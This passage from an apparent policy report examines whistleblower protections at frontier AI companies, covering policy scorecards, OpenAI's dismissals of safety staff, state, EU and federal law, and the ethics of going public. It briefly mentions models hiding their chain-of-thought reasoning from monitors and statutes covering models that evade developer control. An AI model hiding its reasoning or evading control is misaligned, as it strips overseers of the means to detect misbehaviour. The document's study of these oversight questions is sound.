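| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, expert and well-resourced investigators | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
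| Checks for retaliation for at least 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

A panel of outside experts considered these scores when it graded each company on governance and accountability, a category that also covers legal structure and past treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

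The differences between the top three averages are too small to mean much, and some individual scores are doubtful. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way contact, which its policy explicitly offers. A company also gets zero wherever the institute has no information, so a good but secret policy would score badly.

Google's scores rest largely on its own survey answers, which the institute says it cannot verify. Google got 9 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing, and 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. Four months later, former researchers publicised the lifetime clause in their Google DeepMind contracts. The institute says Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its reasonable scores.

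### Where internal channels fail

An internal channel is weakest when the recipient has a stake in the decision the report criticises. Under Meta's planned procedure, a complaint that the company had released a model too early would reach the Chief AI Officer, an executive with an obvious interest in how it is resolved. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports about a policy he helps apply. Complaints about him go to the president, which is better than letting him judge them himself, but the judge is still another executive.

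OpenAI's process raises doubts about who decides what happens to an employee's concern. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the company significantly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including by giving Compliance a larger role in place of the legal team. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives. It also found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, so the committee may hear of the concern only if Compliance passes it on. AIWI found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, although the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks on that point.

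An employee who reports a concern may also learn little about what happened to it. If Compliance tells the engineer only that its review has ended, she won't know whether the committee considered her concern and rejected it or never saw it. AIWI notes that California law calls for monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors, and that OpenAI promises neither in its policy. The company may do both in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on that.

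A promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce too. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss employees without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a company policy does not normally change this. The group cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that going straight to the government is safer, because most whistleblowers report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern seems sensible either way. The group also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees who are unsure whether a danger is real put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

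### The dismissal of a safety executive

OpenAI dismissed its senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objection. She denies discriminating against him.

The timing of the safety executive's dismissal is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of retaliation because someone in her job may object to launches fairly often. Even if OpenAI had grounds for a complaint against her, her dismissal could still have been retaliation if the company would have treated somebody else more leniently. An outside investigator would want to know when the male employee complained, who examined his complaint, how OpenAI had handled similar ones, and whether the people who dismissed her had also wanted the launch. Most of that evidence would be in the company's files, and some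 would be private information about the man who complained.

### The dismissals of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, quoted in The Standard, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The fullest account of the events leading to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

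That summer, researchers at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Reading this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is one of the better ways to notice that a model is misbehaving. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni sent it to an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then wrote a similar proposal with colleagues. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

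Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records of what the AI agents had done. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with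 anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

The three say they received different explanations. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he says that communication was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Financial Express quotes her as saying that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked for the access to be removed, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

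On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the scope of their jobs, and that the company had been developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They warned that "fear and unclear rules" were weakening safety work, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside experts and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

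OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day in a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026). They said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said the company generally keeps employment matters private. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving public details.

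Some facts favour OpenAI's account. The three had criticised the company or the industry publicly for weeks without losing their jobs. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI's written policy lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, so the Signal chats may have broken a rule even if no secret left the company. Korbak feared that the dismissals would become a pretext for pulling back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators.

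OpenAI has not publicly identified any document or message that the dismissed researchers mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. The company said that Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may well be true, but they also destroy evidence that could have cleared him.

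Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah point to the timing of the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch leads AIWI and campaigns on the subject. The sequence makes OpenAI look inconsistent but does not show whether the three people dismissed broke a rule.

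Members of OpenAI's global security investigations team investigated the suspected leak. The *Raising Concerns Policy* also names that team as one of the places where employees can report misconduct. Employees who watched it examine their colleagues' phones may hesitate to take a complaint there, even if the investigation was fair. Neither this dispute nor the one in January appears to have led to a lawsuit, settlement or official finding so far.

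### Deciding in advance what staff may share

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Evaluators need information that a company would normally keep secret, so employees need permission to share it with them. General permission to talk to someone may not be enough. Greenblatt was an outside researcher campaigning against certain model designs, and he was also a METR contractor examining OpenAI's records. If an employee had told him how Astra reasons, that could have been part of METR's investigation, an authorised discussion of the proposal or a leak, depending on what the employee said and which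 of his roles the permission covered.

OpenAI and the researchers could therefore both be partly right about the rules. A policy against sharing sensitive information can be perfectly clear for somebody talking to a journalist and still leave an employee guessing about a conversation with an evaluator. To prevent this, the company would have to write down before the work starts:

- which people at the evaluator may receive information, and for which project
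- which subjects employees may discuss and which they may not
- which messaging systems they must use and how long they must keep the messages
- who decides doubtful cases, and how quickly

An employee who followed such rules could prove it, and a company that dismissed someone for breaking them could say which one.

Anthropic has adopted part of this. In October 2026, it announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), which it said had a high risk of leaking. Employees at least know that this subject is off limits, but it is the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers. An evaluator might see that a new model writes down less of its reasoning but be unable to find out whether the model's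 design is the cause.

Companies have reason to set such limits because a competitor could copy a design after a single leak. During the METR investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. A written procedure for exceptions could help with both concerns. For example, the company could let a named official show a restricted design to one evaluator under strict confidentiality terms, with a right of appeal to the board's safety committee if the official refuses.

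If employees think they could lose their jobs over a wrong guess, they will probably share less than the rules allow, and the evaluator may never find out what they left out. OpenAI says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups.

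## Which disclosures the law protects

If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October sued the company as whistleblowers, they would have to show that they had made a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Much of the dispute concerns their conversations with an outside researcher. Those conversations would probably not count, even if there were good reasons for them, because California law protects reports to the government and to certain people inside the company. What Mikita Balesni says he told a board member and a senior executive might count, but only if he was reporting a suspected violation of law or a danger serious enough to be covered by the state's AI statute.

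### The parts of a whistleblower law

An employee normally has to meet four conditions, and missing any one of them can cost her the protection:

- She belongs to the group that the law covers, which may be all employees, only some of them, or also contractors and former staff.
- She reports something the law covers, which may be only violations of law or also dangers that break no law.
- She is sure enough of her facts.
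- She tells somebody on the law's list of recipients.

Some laws require only good faith, meaning that the employee honestly believes what they report. Others require a reasonable belief, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains is one that someone with similar expertise in the same position would share. An employee can meet either standard and still be wrong.

If the company retaliates, the employee may be able to get her job back, recover lost pay or other damages, or get a court order stopping the retaliation. But she has to prove why the company acted, and most of the evidence is in its files. Many laws therefore divide the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. If the safety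 executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January had made a protected disclosure, the timing would help her show that it contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

A law also needs a rule on contracts, because a company may ask employees to waive their rights. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that the agreement can deter whistleblowers even when a court might not enforce it.

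### California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of law. Employers may not adopt policies that prevent such reports. The section does not cover contractors, although a court might treat one who works full-time for a single company as an employee. It also does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

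SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It imposes new duties on frontier developers, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code now protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken.

Only a "covered employee" gets this extra protection. The law, as FindLaw prints it, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and loss of property from the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The institute points out that a broad reading of the definition could cover everyone who works on information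 security, while a narrow reading might cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. It expects that a court may have to decide.

The danger itself must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

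- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A danger that threatened 49 lives would not meet SB 53's definition, and hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. SB 53 might not cover an employee's warning that criminals would use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions against hospitals.

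A covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior, or a covered colleague who has power to investigate. The statute does not define "federal authority", and the institute doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the companies, but any employee can still report a violation of law to that office because it is a government agency.

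The institute found no requirement that officials keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The text on Counsel Stack lets the attorney general share a covered employee's report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that AIWI found missing from OpenAI's policy. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53, requires only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. A covered employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if a court found her belief honest but unreasonable.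 The statute does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her. It also does not specify who runs the channel, so the company's own lawyers could run it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins, and the divided burden of proof applies. Lawyers disagree about the other remedies. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that she can claim damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and of a proper time limit for suing. Greenberg Traurig also mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but the Institute for Law & AI explains that this figure is for other breaches of SB 53 and that the maximum for retaliation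 is $10,000. That is at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, although summaries of it disagree on this. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole 2025 version. It has rules on safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and registration, but none on retaliation. The section list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section either, and gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

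The RAISE Act leaves employees' rights under other laws intact, and New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers employees, former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. It protects them if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It also protects people who refuse to take part in the activity. The protection applies whether or not reporting was part of the person's job. Ganz and Koch consider this important for safety researchers, whose employers might otherwise argue that raising a concern was just part of their work.

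From January, the RAISE Act will give New York employees more violations to report under section 740. The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An employee could report such a statement to a supervisor or to a public body, which under New York law includes regulators, the police, courts, Congress and its members.

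Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She may skip this step in some circumstances, including when:

- the danger is imminent and serious
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act

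The engineer whose chief executive knowingly released a model after a week of testing could probably rely on the last exception.

She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. A court can order the company to give her job back, pay lost wages and benefits, and pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or maliciously. But the employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, and the statute doesn't require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A court may also make her pay the employer's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact.

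### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, borrows much of SB 53's whistleblower section. It covers the same narrow group of employees, uses the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and requires a similar anonymous reporting channel. Covered employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency. Frontier developers may not enter into or enforce contracts that prevent protected reports, and must tell covered employees about their rights.

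The Illinois definition of a covered employee is harder to read broadly, because Illinois treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An information-security engineer who guards against loss of property therefore has a weaker argument that she is covered.

An employee not covered by Illinois's AI act, SB 315, may still be protected by the general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in force. The general act protects employees who report a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, to a government agency or a superior. It requires only a good-faith belief, while SB 315 requires reasonable cause, so even a covered employee might be better off under the general act.

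She would also need the general law to sue, because the AI act creates no private right of action. The act's fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence, do not apply to retaliation. To connect the two laws, the Illinois General Assembly amended the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act.

From January 2027, employees can report violations of the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it begins on 1 January 2028, so there will be no violations of that duty to report before then.

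The act's confidentiality rule appears to contain a drafting mistake. The rule exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but section 30 is about the act's relation to other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. An employee who wants her report kept confidential may want to ask a lawyer whether another exemption covers it.

### The European Union

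The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, covers a much wider group, including employees, contractors, suppliers and others who learned of a breach through their work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, forced transfer, intimidation and reputational damage. The employer has to prove that it acted for reasons unrelated to the report. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay, and employees cannot waive these rights by contract.

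Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection begins on 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported breaches of the act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the conduct also broke another EU law that the directive covered.

The date for Article 87 did not change when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), though many people described the amendment as a delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems but no change to Article 87. The obligations on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, also stayed in place. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that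 enforcement began on 2 August.

The delay matters to people who work on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the special duties for those systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and an employee can hardly report a breach of a duty before it applies.

Reports about frontier models can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the office's online channel, which accepts documents and anonymous reports in any EU language and lets staff ask the sender questions without learning who she is. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive the reports and need the sender's consent before they share her identity with anyone else. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give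 feedback within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI advised on the channel and says it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but the directive will not protect her job if her contract is under American law, so she would be relying on the office to keep her identity secret. The Commission also invites reports of activities that endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even from people who are not sure the activities break the AI Act. The directive protects only people who had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law, so someone may send a report that the office welcomes and still have no legal protection.

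### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, before Congress as S.1792 and H.R.3460, would protect them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version with co-sponsors from both parties. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes.

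The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It protects reports to a supervisor, the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

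An employee who proved retaliation could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. She would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the important facts if that was later, up to a limit of ten years. Her employer could not use a non-disclosure agreement against her for a protected report, or hold her to an arbitration clause she had signed before the dispute.

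The bill protects reports of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", and Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to this condition. The employee might have to prove both that the danger was real enough and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The condition has a sensible aim, since a company that fixes a problem quickly should not have to face a dispute over it. New York achieves much the same by requiring employees to tell a supervisor first, with clear exceptions, and this rule is far easier to apply than a test of whether a response was appropriate.

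Supporters also want to extend the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations. Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53, so the federal bill would protect an employee who reported a violation of SB 53 only if the same conduct also broke a federal law or created a serious enough danger.

The definition of who may report also has a gap, since it includes a contractor who works directly for a developer but not a researcher employed by an outside testing organisation. Gitau and colleagues cite a similar gap in the law Congress passed to protect employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that the law also covered contractors' employees. Supporters propose that the AI bill cover anyone with access to a non-public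 system under a written agreement with the developer.

Other proposals would increase the penalties for retaliation and make it easier to prove. The bill contains no fine, and supporters suggest one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate, and a rule that any punishment within 90 days of a report counts as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

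Equity needs clearer treatment because it makes up so much of AI workers' pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% in equity. A court might leave that equity, roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, out of back pay. Employees on work visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, which the bill does not address.

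Its contract rule would help mainly after someone has made a disclosure. Supporters also want to forbid employers from discouraging reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for reports to it.

### Why a legislature might choose narrow coverage

An early version of SB 53 protected any employee who reported a "critical risk", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The threshold for such a risk was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. Lawmakers later lowered the number to 50 but protected only covered employees who reported dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for making fewer people eligible for protection.

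There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Staff who manage catastrophic risks are less likely than others to raise a false alarm. State offices with few AI specialists could lose a lot of time on reports from people who saw only part of the evidence. A narrow bill may be easier to pass. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the broader California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The restriction still leaves every employee free to report violations of law.

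Another argument against protecting every disclosure about a frontier model concerns trade secrets and security. The institute warns that under such a law, a company could hire a competitor's employee and get the competitor's model weights or research secrets from her. The law would also protect people who published dangerous technical details.

But those are mainly reasons to limit who may receive a report, since a confidential letter to the attorney general reveals nothing to competitors. People outside the safety team may also know things the team doesn't. A product engineer may know that the company cut testing short to meet a launch date, while the testers don't know why they had so little time.

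Someone who cannot tell whether the vague definition of a covered employee includes her may not lower her estimate of r, the chance of retaliation in the earlier inequality. The requirement that more than 50 people be at risk has a similar effect, because she would have to estimate the harm from something that has never happened. Protecting all employees while keeping the list of recipients short seems the better compromise, and New York and Illinois already do this for dangers in every industry.

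The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A covered employee in California who reveals a secret to report a danger that breaks no law may therefore be safe from dismissal but still risk a trade secrets claim.

### Four people under five sets of rules

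Suppose that four people want to disclose something about the same frontier developer:

- A risk assessor on the safety team tells a state authority that the company published a false statement about catastrophic risk.
- A product engineer tells a government agency that the company rushed its testing, although it broke no law.
- An evaluator works for an outside organisation that tests the model under an agreement with the developer. She tells a government agency that the developer misreported her results.
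- An employee tells a journalist about the false statement.

The table shows whether the law would protect each person from retaliation by the developer. It assumes that the relevant law covers her work, that her belief is reasonable, and that the New York and Illinois AI laws have taken effect. The last column treats the federal bill as if Congress had passed it in its current form.

| Person | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Federal bill |
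|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessor | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes | Yes, if she suspects a breach of EU law | Probably not |
| Product engineer | No, unless she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Only if she suspects a breach of EU law | Yes, if the danger is serious and the company responded badly |
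| Outside evaluator | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Employee who tells a journalist | No | No | Unclear | Only in some circumstances | No |

The risk assessor has the simplest case under state law but one of the weakest under the federal bill. She is reporting a breach of state law to a state authority, and the bill covers neither, though Gitau and colleagues want to add both. She might still qualify for federal protection if the false statement also misled investors, since that could break federal securities law, but she would have to report it to a federal recipient.

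The product engineer might be better protected in Europe than her row suggests. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Even if a week of testing broke no American law, it might give her reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law. In California, she would have to argue that testing the product made her responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that the shortened tests created a danger to more than 50 people.

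American whistleblower laws generally require an employment relationship, and the evaluator has none with the developer. If she were a freelancer working directly for the developer, New York's law and the federal bill would cover her, but California's would still exclude her. The developer could also punish her in ways that do not look like dismissal, such as ending the testing agreement or refusing to work with her, and her own employer might then move her to another project to keep the contract. The EU directive fits her position much better because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

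An employee who goes to a journalist has almost no protection in the United States. California and New York protect reports to the authorities and within the company. Ganz and Koch describe a right to disclose publicly as unprecedented in American law, and recommend one at least for imminent and serious dangers. Illinois may soon unintentionally create a limited version. Most parts of its Whistleblower Act specify who must receive the report, but the new sentence about violations of the AI act does not. An employee could argue that lawmakers left this out on purpose. The company would answer that lawmakers would have mentioned press disclosures if they had meant to protect them, and a court would have to decide.

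In the EU, a whistleblower can go to the press if she has already reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time allowed. She can go sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

An American employee can report the false statement to the attorney general before she calls a journalist. The law would then forbid the company from punishing her for the report, but the company could say it had fired her for the interview.

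## Resignations, open letters and leaks to the press

An employee may risk dismissal by going public because no official recipient could act on her concern. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought competition would push every developer to take dangerous risks. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, so the company's Responsible Scaling Officer would have had no breach to investigate. California's attorney general could have done little either, since a race between companies is not a violation of law and probably not a "specific and substantial" danger. Coxon wanted to persuade other researchers and the public, and a report to a hotline would probably not have reached them.

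Other employees go public because an internal report failed or they don't trust the people who would receive one. They usually resign publicly, sign a joint letter or leak to a journalist, and the choice affects how much they can say and how well others can check their claims.

### What each form can carry

When someone resigns under their own name, readers can find out where they worked and on what. Giving up a well-paid job is also good evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right. But former employees normally remain bound by confidentiality terms, so they often describe attitudes and leave out documents. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the risks but were "locked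 in a race to get there first". Neither statement includes a date, decision or test result that a reader could check.

A joint letter spreads the risk among its signatories, because a company would find it hard to dismiss a thousand people for signing. But the organisers need wording that a thousand people will accept. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* quotes the central request, for "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which employees could support without accusing their employers of anything.

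thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic even endorsed the letter. Yet on one copy of the list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but so many anonymous signatures suggest that sharing the risk and having the boss sign do not reassure everybody. The 2024 Right to Warn letter, which made sharper demands of the signatories' own employers, had only 13 signatories.

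An anonymous leak can be far more specific. The OpenAI documents that Kelsey Piper published in 2024 included dates and executives' signatures, so readers could compare them with what the executives had said. When a source provides only an account of events, readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of someone they cannot identify. The company may also suspect the wrong person. OpenAI's search for the source of the report about Astra's hidden reasoning led investigators to three researchers who deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

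### When going public is permitted and when it is required

Philosophers usually treat public whistleblowing as something that needs a justification, since an employee owes her company some loyalty and a mistaken accusation can hurt her colleagues. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what became the standard test, with one set of conditions for when an employee may go public and a stricter set for when she must. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. An employee may go public about a product's safety if:

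1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. she has made her concerns known to her superiors
3. she got no satisfaction from them and has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong
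5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm

De George's list does not mention legality, so his test can cover dangers that California's law leaves out for most employees. One example is the case of the engineer whose safety team asked for a month of testing and got a week. The model might help somebody carry out a deadly attack, or it might be harmless.

De George wrote of harm that "will be done", but the engineer cannot be sure that harm will occur. If the condition required near certainty, nobody could meet it for a catastrophic risk until it was too late to go public. It seems better to let a serious chance of harm satisfy the condition. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people is, on average, as bad as the certain loss of 50 lives, which few people would call trivial.

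The engineer can tell her superiors, but she may be unable to exhaust every channel if, as at OpenAI, employees have no direct route to the board's safety committee. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a TU Delft course page, gives a less strict version of this condition, under which she need only use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. She would then probably be permitted to speak out once her manager and the compliance team had turned her down.

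She almost certainly has no duty to. She can document that testing lasted a week, but she can't show that the model is dangerous, because that evidence might have come from the missing three weeks of tests. Awkwardly, a company that tests less leaves its employees with less evidence, and so with less of a duty to warn anyone. The last condition is no easier to meet, since the company might ignore the publicity or a competitor might release a similar model a month later. TU Delft's version requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, but even that might be hard for her to meet.

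The philosopher Michael Davis thought the standard theory of whistleblowing did not fit what people know about real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly's testimony could not have saved the seven astronauts, who were already dead, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower. Davis derives the obligation to blow the whistle "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*).

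According to CIO Wiki's summary of Davis's account, an employee must go public when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Davis's full list of conditions also requires these beliefs to be justified and true.

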